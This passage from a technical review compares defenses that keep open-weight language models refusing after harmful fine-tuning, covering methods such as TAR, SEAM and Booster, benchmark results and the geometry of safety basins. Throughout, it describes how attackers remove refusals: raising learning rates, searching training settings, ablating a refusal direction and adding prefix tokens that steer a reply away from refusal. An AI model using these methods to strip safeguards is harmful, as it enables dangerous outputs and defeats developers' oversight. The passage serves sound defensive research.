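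Wang and colleagues tested a simpler version of this attack by adding the legitimate loss to the attacker's objective. As they raised the weight on that loss from 0 to 0.2, the harmfulness of the SEAM model rose from 3.1 to 9.4 and its general accuracy rose from 42.7% to 44.6%. They did not test larger loss weights, and they left for future work attacks designed specifically to preserve a model's abilities. Another attack uses no harmful fine-tuning and instead edits the model's weights to remove an internal direction associated with refusal. It succeeded 98% of the time against SEAM and 99% against the undefended model.

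### What if harmful and legitimate tasks share directions?

Harmful and legitimate answers share most of their grammar and vocabulary, but a released model has already learned these, so the gradients from the two kinds of answer may still be able to oppose each other. Wang and colleagues plotted gradients from one weight matrix. Those from harmful and legitimate batches overlapped in the undefended model but lay on opposite sides in the SEAM model. However, the plot omits the direction of greatest variation, along which the two kinds of batch already differed in every model.

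The gradients for harmful and legitimate tasks should oppose each other less once the model starts to break down. A model that can only write "error" or strings of common words gives fluent harmful answers a low probability, so its harmful loss is high. Further harmful training should then push it to relearn grammar, which would also help with legitimate tasks. Opposing gradients at release therefore can't fully explain a lasting collapse.

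One possible explanation is that strong attacks on SEAM make training diverge, as they do with SpecDef. The sudden drop in accuracy between learning rates of 0.00008 and 0.0001 is consistent with this. But SEAM models also collapsed at a learning rate of 0.000001 when the attack lasted 50,000 steps, which suggests that collapse doesn't require a high learning rate. The damage was also hard to undo. When Wang and colleagues trained a collapsed model on 10,000 examples for 50 passes, its accuracy rose from 24.5% to at most 25.8%. Tracking the harmful and legitimate losses throughout an attack would show whether the harmful loss ever falls far before the legitimate loss rises.

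### Can these defenses damage legitimate fine-tuning?

On clearly harmless tasks, the damage is small. After fine-tuning, SEAM's accuracy was within half a point of the undefended model's on film reviews and news, and 1.5 points lower on mathematics. CTRAP was within a point of ordinary alignment on average, but lost three points on mathematics with Qwen2-7B. A TAR model protected against biology attacks improved from 59.7% to 64.7% on economics questions after training on economics texts.

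Customers whose data includes some harmful examples face a greater risk. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that a small amount of hazardous material in legitimate data could leave a TAR model performing poorly. The evidence for SEAM is more reassuring. After fine-tuning on data that was 20% harmful, a SEAM model scored 9.5 for harmfulness, compared with 76.6 for the undefended model, and its general accuracy was almost unchanged at 50.8%. Yi and colleagues measured CTRAP's accuracy on legitimate tasks only with clean data, so their results do not cover customers who accidentally upload a few harmful examples.

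Sensitive but legitimate data is the hardest case, because it may push the weights in nearly the same direction as harmful data. Wang and colleagues trained SEAM on 2,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous. Its general accuracy rose from 50.8% to 52.4%, and wrongful refusals fell from 16% to 8%. But they used LoRA, and even openly harmful data had left SEAM's accuracy at about 48% in LoRA attacks, so the test was too gentle to show whether sensitive data can destroy the model. A better test would train all the weights on the same requests, at the learning rates that destroyed the model with harmful data.

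PATCHER contains no trap, but it resisted the attack less well when the attacker mixed the harmful examples with general instructions instead of mathematics problems. The average attack success rate rose from about 21% to 43%. The paper suggests that general instructions resemble the harmful examples more closely and so interfere more with the learned refusals.

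## How long do the defenses last when the attacker controls the training?

Raising the learning rate alone lifted the average success rate of attacks on PATCHER from about 21% to 64%. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can change every training setting, so a test of defenses for open-weight models has to cover a range of them. Most published comparisons vary the learning rate, the length of training or both.

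### Five defenses on purely harmful data

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned defended versions of Llama-2-7B on only harmful examples, using LoRA and AdamW. They first varied the number of passes over the data and measured the harmful score on 699 unseen requests.

| Defense | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes | 50 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
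| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
| Vaccine | 1.6 | 8.3 | 30.0 | 55.1 | 59.4 |
| Booster | 1.4 | 2.6 | 24.3 | 48.8 | 51.9 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

BECON and Booster keep the score below 4 for ten passes, but by 50 passes both score near 50. After 100 passes, all five defenses score between 52 and 59. Nguyen and colleagues write that BECON still resists better than TAR and RepNoise, but its lead of two or three points on 699 questions could be due to chance. TAR's score barely changes after 20 passes, which suggests that a model ends up near 55 once it stops refusing.

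RepNoise's apparent lead over BECON at 20 passes comes from single runs. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test with three random seeds, RepNoise scored 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9, an average of 32.3. BECON averaged 25.6, and its three scores were within three points of each other. *Representation Noising* (2024), which introduced RepNoise, reports the same instability. The model withstood three passes over the attack data with one seed but failed after a single pass with another, at the same learning rate.

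The comparison does not include a model with ordinary alignment, so it shows which defense lasts longest but not how much longer any of them lasts than ordinary alignment does.

Nguyen and colleagues then varied the learning rate. The scores at 0.00001 match the five-pass column above, so these runs appear to use five passes.

| Defense | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
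| TAR | 28.5 | 42.6 | 56.1 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 10.2 | 13.0 | 9.6 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| Vaccine | 0.9 | 1.6 | 35.6 | 54.4 | 57.8 |
| Booster | 1.0 | 1.4 | 34.5 | 49.1 | 56.2 |
| BECON | 1.1 | 1.0 | 34.3 | 47.9 | 54.5 |

RepNoise's 9.6 at 0.00005 is another lucky seed. Its average over three seeds was 32.7, about the same as BECON's 33.4.

The two tables together show that the number of passes is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. BECON scores 47.9 after five passes at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 50.2 after 50 passes at a tenth of that rate. Booster scores 49.1 and 48.8 in the same two settings. Adam's step length is proportional to the learning rate, so over this range a higher rate has much the same effect as longer training. A defense that lasts ten passes at one learning rate may last only one or two at a higher one.

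Nguyen and colleagues also tested BECON against an attacker who trains all the weights, using 100 harmful examples. The harmful score rose from 0.9 after one pass through them to 5.9 after five. Five passes take only about 35 steps at a batch size of 16, and the score was still rising when the test ended.

BECON makes the model worse at some tasks. Compared with the undefended base model, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.7% on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, and from 59.0% to 55.3% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. MMLU barely changed, and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 38.9% to 42.5%. After fine-tuning on legitimate data, accuracy was 4 points higher on news but fell from 18.2% to 16.0% on mathematics. Safety training in general may cause the loss on mathematics, because the same model scored 12.2% after ordinary alignment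 and fine-tuning on clean data.

### Relearning hazardous biology at different learning rates

Rosati and colleagues measured delay directly by counting the steps an attacker needed to bring a model above 60% on the WMDP biology questions, stopping at 510 steps. The table includes TAR, RepNoise and RMU, along with two unlearning methods, ELM and GradDiff, and representation rerouting (RR), which disrupts a model's internal representations of harmful text. Each figure is an average of three runs.

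| Model | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected Llama-3.1-8B | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RR | 300 | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| RMU | Not reached | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | Not reached | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| GradDiff | Not reached | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | Not reached | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered pretraining (different base model) | Not tested | Not tested | Not reached | 126 |

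At the lowest learning rate, four of the defended Llama models look equally safe, but their final accuracies differ widely. The RMU model had reached 55.8% by step 510 and would probably have passed the target soon afterward. The TAR model had risen only from 29.0% to 30.7%.

At ten times that rate, TAR lasts 66 steps and the unprotected model lasts 20. At the rates where the attack succeeds, TAR lasts three to seven times as long as the unprotected model. GradDiff lasts even longer on average at 0.000005 and 0.00001. But if the only test had been at 0.000001, both defenses would have seemed to stop the attack altogether.

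Some of the averages also come from runs that differed widely. GradDiff's average of 223 steps had a standard deviation of 248, which is consistent with two runs of about 80 steps and one that never reached the target. A developer who saw only that last run would have greatly overestimated how long the defense lasts.

The unprotected model began at 48.2%, while the defended Llama models began between 20% and 33%. This head start seems to matter little, because ELM began the lowest, at 20.4%, and at a learning rate of 0.00001 it needed only about three more steps than the unprotected model.

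The last row uses models from *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data. Filtering withholds the knowledge from the model instead of changing how a finished model responds to training. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the filtered model rose only from 40.8% to 47.6% in 510 steps, and at 0.00003 it lasted 126 steps, almost twice as long as TAR.

However, the filtered model has a different base model, for which the lowest learning rate that works is about 0.00001, compared with about 0.000001 for Llama. At these minimums, both the filtered model and TAR lasted all 510 steps. Both lasted 126 steps at higher rates, the filtered model at three times its minimum and TAR at five times. Filtering may still be the better protection, but showing that would require a comparison with an unfiltered version of the same base model.

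This sweep did not include BECON, but Nguyen and colleagues tested it separately by adding it to NPO, the unlearning method described earlier, on Zephyr-7B-beta. After the model relearned from 60 texts, its accuracy on the biology questions was 36% with BECON and 63% without it. SAM lowered accuracy less in Fan and colleagues' similar test, from 63% to 55%. But Nguyen and colleagues used a single learning rate, and 60 texts made only 15 updates, so their result covers only the early part of an attack and doesn't show how long BECON lasts.

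### Doubling the learning rate in a provider's recipe

Even in the mixed-data setting, where the provider chooses the learning rate, a modest change in that rate can remove most of a defense's benefit. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a rate of 0.00002, twice Booster's default. Booster's first author also co-wrote *Panacea*, so this was not a hostile test. The table compares its results with Huang and colleagues' original ones. Both studies fine-tuned Llama2-7B for 20 passes in batches of ten, with 10% harmful data. Each cell gives the harmful score for ordinary alignment, then for Booster.

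| Task | Learning rate 0.00001 | Learning rate 0.00002 |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 33.7 → 8.3 | 55.5 → 49.5 |
| News | 30.7 → 7.1 | 54.3 → 46.5 |
| Mathematics | 23.2 → 9.5 | 45.8 → 42.3 |

Booster removed more than half the harm at the lower learning rate but less than a sixth at the higher one. When 15% or 20% of the mathematics data was harmful, the Booster model ended slightly worse than the ordinary one. The *Panacea* experiments gave the defense 1,000 harmful examples instead of 5,000, but Huang and colleagues had found that 500 were enough, so the learning rate is the more likely cause of the weaker results.

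Vaccine and RepNoise did better than Booster on mathematics, with scores of 25.4 and 32.0, but gave almost no protection on film reviews or news. Both also weakened when the harmful examples came from a different dataset than the defense used. With 10% harmful data of this kind, attacks succeeded 84.8% of the time after ordinary alignment, 81.5% with RepNoise and 73.7% with Vaccine.

Wang, Huang and colleagues tracked Vaccine, RepNoise and ordinary alignment during fine-tuning, and the harmful score rose in all three cases, though more slowly with a defense. They overstate this result in the abstract, where they conclude that models with such defenses still learn harmful content within "a few fine-tuning steps". Their default run has 2,000 steps. They take the result as a reason to repair models after fine-tuning, and their method does this by adding a calculated change to the finished weights.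 Only a provider can rely on that step, because an attacker with the weights would leave it out.

### Searching for the attacker's best setting

All the tests so far use settings the researchers picked. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for the worst case instead. They tested nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, using an automated search to try 40 combinations of training settings for each pairing of model and attack. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. A grader rated each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether it complied and how specific and convincing it was, so garbled answers scored low.

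Each model's score rose above 0.74 under at least one attack. Larger size gave no protection either. In a smaller test without added defenses, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version.

Hossain and colleagues also trained seven defenses into Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using each original paper's recommended settings. Booster's average score under malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct but had no effect on the other two. T-Vaccine, a version of Vaccine that shifts only selected layers, damaged the Llama models so badly that they scored below 10% on MMLU-Pro, and attacks still raised their harm scores to 0.70 or more.

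The TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues released did somewhat better, with a worst-case harm score 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. But before any attack, its MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. About 8 points of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The grader gives higher harm scores to specific and convincing answers, so TAR's score may be lower partly because the model is less capable.

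These results could underrate methods designed for gentler attacks, so Hossain and colleagues ran a weakened attack with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, and tuned the settings of Booster and TAR against it. Tuned Booster lowered the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Tuned TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The same tuned models all had harm scores of at least 0.82 against the full-strength LoRA attack.

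The benchmark does not include BECON, SEAM or CTRAP, and it measures harm after the attack rather than the number of training steps needed to break a defense. According to a review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, developers often report that their defenses resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most.

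### What is a delay worth?

A defense that delays the loss of refusals can fully protect against accidental removal, because it only has to last until the user finishes training on the legitimate task. The weakened attack in *TamperBench* is a reasonable model of this case, and tuned Booster nearly neutralized it on one of the two models with reported results. But the benefit depends on the user's data, and Booster hardly helped when customers trained on general instructions, one of the most common kinds of fine-tuning data.

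A provider that fixes the learning rate and the number of training passes can check in advance whether a defense holds up, because it needs to test only those settings. But doubling the learning rate undid most of Booster's benefit, so a provider that lets customers choose the rate would have to test the highest one it allows.

Against a determined attacker, a defense lasts only as long as the quickest successful attack takes. In Rosati and colleagues' sweep, that attack took ten steps on the unprotected model and 66 on TAR. Huang and colleagues' default run completes 2,000 short LoRA steps in about six minutes, and at that pace the 56 extra steps take about ten seconds. Training all the weights on long biology texts is slower, but the extra steps would still probably take only minutes. The attacker may also have to search for a good learning rate, but even with 40 attempts, as in *TamperBench*,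 the whole attack would take a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train a model from scratch.

Proponents of these methods reply that a safeguard can be worthwhile without being unbreakable. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker with a limited budget, for example 500 steps of fine-tuning. Like Rosati and colleagues, they exclude anyone who could afford to train a model from scratch. They also argue that developers have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, and that a developer may be liable if anyone can easily remove its model's safeguards. On this view, a defense is progress if it withstands more attacks, or stronger ones, than previous defenses did.

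Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, accept that durable safeguards could make attacks harder, but warn against relying on the current ones. From their case studies, they conclude that even testing these defenses is very difficult, and that tests can easily make them look more durable than they are. They want researchers to limit their claims to narrow, well-defined threat models that the researchers have tested rigorously.

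*Representation Noising* reports a learning rate that defeated its defense, RepNoise, but does so in an appendix because the main results were meant to cover settings at which other methods had succeeded. The paper is open about this choice, but someone who read only the main results would overestimate the defense.

The two sides disagree more about how to measure the resources an attack needs than about whether they matter. If a defense is meant to increase those resources, it should be judged by the successful attack that needs the fewest, because an attacker has no reason to use a worse one. Results at a single learning rate can't identify that attack. By this measure, TAR increases the resources needed several times over, which is a real improvement, but the original amount is so small that few attackers would notice the increase.

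A much larger increase in cost would deter more people, but Rosati and colleagues expect that it would not stop a state developing weapons. Higher costs also deter fewer people when the weights are open, because one person can pay to remove the safeguards and publish the altered model, which everyone else can then get for free.

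## What do the defenses show about where safety sits in the weights?

An attacker can often use a few dozen training steps to remove refusals that took a developer thousands of steps to build. One possible reason is that refusals depend on a few directions in the space of weights, and harmful training quickly moves the weights along them. Researchers have examined this idea directly by moving a model's weights in chosen directions and recording when it stops refusing. The defenses provide a different kind of evidence because each one alters the loss surface around a model, so testing a defense also tests whether the shape of that surface affects how long refusals last.

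### Safety basins

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, shifted the released weights of four open chat models in random directions. They drew a random number for every weight, then scaled the numbers in each layer to match the overall size of that layer's weights. They added α times these numbers to the weights, so α = 0.1 changes every layer by 10% of its size. They tested about 20 values of α between −0.5 and 0.5, giving the model 80 harmful requests from AdvBench at each value and counting the answers that contained no refusal phrase.

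All four models kept refusing within some distance of the released weights, a region Peng and colleagues named a safety basin. Beyond it, the attack success rate rose almost vertically. General ability, measured by scores on mathematics, history and policy questions, was highest at the released weights and declined gradually with distance. Gibberish can be counted as compliance when a test only looks for refusal phrases, but Peng and colleagues report that the models still wrote fluently where the attack success rate was high.

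They summarize a basin with a score called VISAGE, short for "volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation". If S(α) is the attack success rate in percent, then

VISAGE = average of 100 − S(α), over all sampled α where S(α) < 100

The final score is an average over three random directions. A higher score means that nearby weights are safer, but because of the condition S(α) < 100, the score mostly measures the basin's depth. Suppose tests at five distances give attack success rates of 0, 0, 40, 100 and 100. The formula ignores the last two and gives a score of 87. A model with a much wider basin, whose rates are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 40, scores only 92.

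Peng and colleagues propose using VISAGE to predict how much damage fine-tuning will do. Their evidence comes from fine-tuning all the weights of two models on harmful examples. The table gives the attack success rate on 520 requests.

| Model | VISAGE | Before fine-tuning | After 10 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.3 | 0.2% | 85.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.3 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 96.7% |

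The model with the higher VISAGE score did slightly better, but it also started out safer, and both models lost most of their refusals after ten examples. The paper gives Vicuna a score of 77.4 elsewhere, so part of the difference between the models may be noise. A high score does not mean a model can withstand harmful fine-tuning.

Peng and colleagues also plotted the path of harmful fine-tuning and found that each pass over the data took the model farther from its starting point, until it left the basin. They drew the plot through the fine-tuned model's final weights, so the path had to end somewhere unsafe. Their test with mixed data is more informative. Adding 100 safe examples to 100 harmful ones kept the attack success rate at or below about 1%, even after ten passes. The model could therefore train for longer and still refuse harmful requests, because the safe examples changed the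 direction in which its weights moved.

The basin also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's request. Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 had a VISAGE score of 74.1 with its default system prompt, 20.8 with none and 85.7 with the one written for Llama 2. The weights were the same in all three cases, so at least part of what the score measures lies outside them.

### A basin that is narrow in some directions

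Random directions are a poor guide to an attack because training does not move the weights at random. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured two specific directions instead. The alignment direction runs from a base model's weights to those of its safety-trained version, and the harmful direction is the change that fine-tuning on harmful examples produces. For each, the paper found the largest relative change that left the model safe.

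| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.129 | 0.0099 | 13 |
| Qwen-2 | 0.659 | 0.0149 | 44 |
| Gemma-2 | 0.307 | 0.0046 | 67 |

A change of about 1% in the harmful direction was enough to make Llama-2 unsafe. Yang and colleagues call this a "narrow safety basin". Random changes of that size would hardly show in Peng and colleagues' plots, because neighboring points are about 5% apart.

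They go further and conclude that movement at right angles to the alignment direction is dangerous, citing an average cosine similarity of 0.0006 between the harmful and alignment directions. But in a space with billions of dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. Their random directions had a similarity of 0.0085 to the alignment direction, and models tolerate random changes fairly well. Being at right angles to the alignment direction therefore can't be what makes a direction harmful.

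The same problem affects the main test of their defense, AsFT, which a provider applies during fine-tuning. AsFT penalizes the part of each weight change perpendicular to the alignment direction. Strengthening this penalty lowered the harmful score, whereas penalizing movement along the alignment direction did not. But the first penalty restrains almost all movement and the second very little, so a penalty built around a random direction might have worked about as well as the first. Yang and colleagues do not report that comparison.

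A variant of AsFT gives better evidence that particular directions in the weights matter. It uses harmful data to identify harmful directions and steers fine-tuning away from them. On news data that was 10% harmful, the harmful score averaged 14.8 with ordinary fine-tuning, 9.0 with the variant and 3.2 with the original AsFT. Accuracy was about 84% in all three, so neither version worked simply by stopping the model from learning. The original's larger effect may come partly from restricting more of the change in the weights.

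### What remains after ordinary fine-tuning?

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions with human-written answers, and used VISAGE to compare the resulting models. The table shows each model's VISAGE score and how often it gave harmful answers to AdvBench requests.

| Method | Harmful answers | VISAGE |
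|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 24.7% | 21.1 |
| Vaccine | 19.3% | 28.8 |
| SaLoRA | 3.4% | 32.1 |
| Curvature-aware restoration | 1.5% | 56.1 |

SaLoRA adds a fixed module that keeps new features separate from the ones the model uses for safety. Curvature-aware restoration repairs a model after fine-tuning by raising its loss on harmful examples. It changes the weights in the direction H⁻¹∇h, where H is the Hessian of the loss on legitimate data and ∇h is the gradient of the loss on the harmful examples. Multiplying by the inverse of H favors directions in which the legitimate loss is flat, so the repair does little damage to useful abilities.

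The two measures rank the methods in the same order, but the gaps between methods differ. SaLoRA gave less than a fifth as many harmful answers as Vaccine, yet its VISAGE score was only 3.3 points higher. These scores also describe the models after fine-tuning, so they can't show whether a wide basin beforehand would have helped a model stay safe.

Bach and colleagues argue that fine-tuning displaces safety instead of erasing it. They plotted losses around Llama-3-8B-Instruct before and after fine-tuning, moving the weights a short way in two directions based on gradients. The pattern of curvature differed by 1.46% for harmful requests and 20.37% for general instructions. But their measure is based on correlation, so it ignores scale and would show no difference if the surface became twice as steep and twice as curved everywhere.

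It is also unclear how closely this loss relates to refusals. The harmful dataset consists of instructions, and the paper's formula covers a whole text, so the result may describe how well the model predicts harmful requests rather than whether it answers them. When Bach and colleagues fine-tuned the closely related Llama-3.1-8B on Dolly with ordinary LoRA, its share of harmful answers rose from 1.4% to 25.5%. Even if its loss surface also kept its shape, the model became less likely to refuse harmful requests.

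Another of their tests suggests why refusals are so easy to lose. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.4% of the requests. When the researchers added four tokens chosen to steer the reply away from a refusal, without changing the weights, 47.4% of the attacks succeeded. Much of this model's safety therefore depends on how a reply begins, and fine-tuning may need to change little more than the probabilities of the first few words to remove it.

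### How harmless training can bend toward sensitive directions

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* offers a theory of why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. It describes sensitivity with the Fisher matrix. For a request u and an answer a, let s be the gradient of log p(a | u; w), which shows how each weight affects the probability of that answer. The Fisher matrix is

F = average of ssᵀ

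over safety-related requests and answers drawn from the model itself. If the released model already reproduces the intended safe answers, a small weight change δ raises the alignment loss by about ½δᵀFδ. The eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues are therefore the directions in which a small change does the most harm to safe behavior.

If only a few directions are sensitive, most of a random change to the weights lies outside them. With n weights, d sensitive directions contain about d/n of the change's squared length. For a model with 7 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, a random change of length 100 moves the weights only about 0.04 within those directions.

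By the same reasoning, training on an unrelated task should be safe if its gradient has almost no component in those directions. The theory's main point is that this protection may not last. Let q be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the released weights and let H now be that loss's Hessian. After a short training time t, gradient descent with very small steps has changed the weights by about

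−tq + ½t²Hq

Hq can have a component in the sensitive directions even if q has none. The paper defines an "Alignment Instability Condition" with three parts: safety depends on a few sharply curved directions, the fine-tuning gradient starts almost at right angles to them, and Hq has a component in them.

A made-up model has two weights, x and z, and starts at (0, 0). Its alignment loss is 50x², so only x matters for safety. Its fine-tuning loss is z + xz, whose gradient at the start is (0, 1), so training at first changes only z. As soon as z falls below zero, the slope along x becomes negative, and training starts to increase x too.

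| Training time t | x | Alignment loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.0013 |
| 0.2 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 | 0.081 | 0.33 |

The drift along x grows as t², where t is the training time, and the alignment loss grows as the square of the drift, or t⁴. Doubling the training time therefore makes the loss about 16 times as large. The loss stays almost flat at first and then climbs steeply, which could make a gradual process look like a sudden failure. If training pushed along x from the start, as harmful fine-tuning probably does, the drift would grow as t and the loss as t².

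The paper presents this fourth-power growth as a general result, but its proof has a gap. The lower bound on the loss subtracts an error term that can be as large as a constant times t³. For small t, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the bound can be negative, in which case it guarantees nothing. If the model's answers do not change at all to first order, the calculation does give growth of order t⁴, but the curvature of the answers' log-probabilities contributes a second term of the same order, which could add to the first or cancel it. The law is therefore plausible but unproven, and it assumes gradient descent with very small steps rather than Adam.

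### Do the measurements support the theory?

The experiments test two parts of the theory, starting with whether the Fisher matrix has a few dominant directions. The researchers computed gradients for 100 safe answers from BeaverTails, compressed them with a random projection, and found that the eigenvalues fell steeply in every weight matrix. But 100 gradients can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some concentration was certain. Neural networks also often have a few dominant directions of curvature, and the researchers did not plot the same spectrum for ordinary answers, so the result does not show that safety is unusual in this respect.

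The second test asks whether movement in the sensitive directions predicts harm. The researchers fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and computed an overlap score for each run, δᵀFδ, where δ is the total weight change after the same random projection. Gemini 2.5 Flash then graded the models' answers to AdvBench requests for harm from 1 to 5. These are the grades for Llama-3.2-3B:

| Training data | LoRA | All weights |
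|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 random instructions | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| 100 instructions selected for risk | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Risky financial advice | 4.71 | 3.82 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.89 | 4.51 |

When the researchers trained all the weights, the overlap score was clearly higher for bad advice and openly harmful answers than for ordinary data. It missed one risky dataset, the 100 selected instructions, which look harmless but have gradients similar to those of harmful examples. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harm, although LoRA training on risky financial advice did even more damage than training all the weights. The researchers suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which a Fisher matrix measured at the released weights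 does not capture.

The paper also states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but LoRA training on summaries and mathematics left Llama-3.2-3B's grade essentially unchanged.

The successful half of this test also has limits. The overlap score grows with the square of the update's length, so a dataset could score highly because it moved the weights farther. Dividing the score by the squared length would show how much the direction matters. Because the score requires the finished weight change, a developer can use it as a warning before any safety test, but only after training. The experiments do not track the alignment loss over time or measure how strongly Hq points into the sensitive directions, so they do not test the t⁴ law itself.

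### Can all these pictures be true at once?

The studies measure different things, so those that place a safety-trained model in a broad basin don't necessarily conflict with those that place it on a narrow ridge. The basin describes how refusals respond to random changes to the weights. The Fisher matrix describes how sensitive the probabilities of safe answers are to weight changes in each direction. Booster and its successors act on the harmful loss along its own gradient.

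Suppose a hypothetical model has one million weights, of which only 100 affect refusals, and it refuses as long as the combined movement of those 100 weights is less than 0.1. A random change of length r moves them by about r/100, so the model keeps refusing under random changes up to a length of about 10. This limit is similar in nearly every random direction because the contributions of the 100 weights average out, which would fit Peng and colleagues' finding that three random directions give almost the same VISAGE score as eight. But a change confined to the 100 sensitive weights removes the refusals at a length of 0.1.

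A defense like Booster might reduce the slope of the harmful loss without changing the basin's radius or which 100 weights control refusals. Suppose the slope is 2 in the sensitive directions, so a simulated harmful step of length 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.2. If the defense reduced the slope to 0.2, the same step would lower the loss by 0.02, and plain gradient descent would need ten times as many steps to leave the basin. Adam rescales small gradients, so an attack that uses it on purely harmful data might need no more steps than before.

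Two results from the defenses fit this picture. Booster needed only 50 harmful examples for its simulated steps, perhaps because many harmful requests push the weights in similar directions. Removing one internal direction defeated SEAM almost every time, so the model's refusals still depended on a component that an attacker could find, regardless of how SEAM had changed the effects of harmful training.

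### Does a flat harmful loss make a model robust?

The best evidence that the shape of the loss surface matters comes from experiments that change that shape without changing the model's outputs. Rosati and colleagues rewrote the weights of several defended models to raise the curvature, and harmful training often regained its speed. The rewrite didn't change the answers the models gave before the attack, so differences in behavior can't explain the faster training. A defended model's resistance can therefore depend on the local shape of the loss surface, at least for the methods they tested.

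Flatness may not explain why every defense works. BECON's conditioning terms produced most of its benefit on two of three tasks for Llama-2-7B, even without the penalty that flattens the harmful loss, so protection in the mixed-data setting doesn't require a gentle slope everywhere.

Landscape plots are weaker evidence than they appear. Nguyen and colleagues plotted attack success around models defended with BECON and Booster, and reported VISAGE scores of 31.8 and 18.8 respectively. The gap between the scores matches BECON's lead on partly harmful data, but not the near tie between the two defenses on purely harmful data. Nguyen and colleagues do not report a score for ordinary alignment, so the plots do not show whether either defense widened or deepened the basin. The plots also follow random directions, not the direction of the harmful gradient that both defenses are designed to shrink.

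Booster's success could have two other explanations. One is that its model begins fine-tuning with a much lower harmful loss, about 1.7 compared with 3.9 after ordinary alignment. These models train on cross-entropy loss, which has a smaller gradient when the target is more likely. For a single target token with probability p, the gradient with respect to that token's score, before the scores are converted to probabilities, has size 1 − p. Lowering the loss from 3.9 to 1.7 raises p from 0.02 to 0.18 and so reduces this gradient from 0.98 to 0.82.

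If every token had the average loss, the lower starting point would shrink this part of the gradient by only about a sixth. Real answers mix very likely and very unlikely tokens, so the effect could be larger. The two models' loss curves also cross, which suggests a real difference in slope, so the starting loss probably isn't the whole explanation. None of the studies compares models that start with the same harmful loss but different slopes.

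The other explanation, that Booster avoids overfitting to refusals, is not enough to explain its result. Less overfitting would let the model learn a customer's task with smaller weight changes and so lose less of its safety. But Vaccine and RepNoise brought a similar gain in accuracy on clean film reviews and gave far less protection.

### One model, many surfaces

A more basic difficulty is that two models can behave identically and differ in flatness. Dinh and colleagues showed this in *Sharp minima can generalize for deep nets* (2017), with the kind of rewriting that SpecDef later used. In a network with ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, multiplying one layer by 10 and dividing the next by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but it makes the curvature 100 times smaller for the first layer's weights and 100 times larger for the second's. Dinh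 and colleagues used this to question whether flatness alone can explain why networks generalize.

VISAGE avoids this problem because it scales each random change to the size of the layer, but it doesn't avoid all such problems. Suppose a layer multiplies each of two inputs by 1. Someone rewrites it to multiply them by 1,000 and 1, then adds a layer that divides the first result by 1,000, so the outputs stay the same. A random change of 10% of the layer's size is now large enough to swamp the second multiplier, and the added layer doesn't correct that. The rewritten model would have a much smaller safety basin, even though it gives the same answers.

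The Fisher matrix raises a similar issue. If two weights have Fisher values of 100 and 1, safety seems to depend mainly on the first. Replacing that weight x with u = 10x changes its Fisher value to 1, and the two weights now look equally sensitive. For a particular small change in the model, δᵀFδ stays the same if both δ and F are expressed in the new weights. But the rescaling can change whether safety appears concentrated in a few directions and whether a gradient is at right angles to them.

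These differences affect training. Gradient descent adjusts the particular weights a model has, so two models that compute the same function with different weights can follow different paths and need different numbers of steps. The table separates claims about behavior from claims that also depend on the weights or the optimizer.

| Claim | Can rewriting the same function change it? | Does it depend on the optimizer? |
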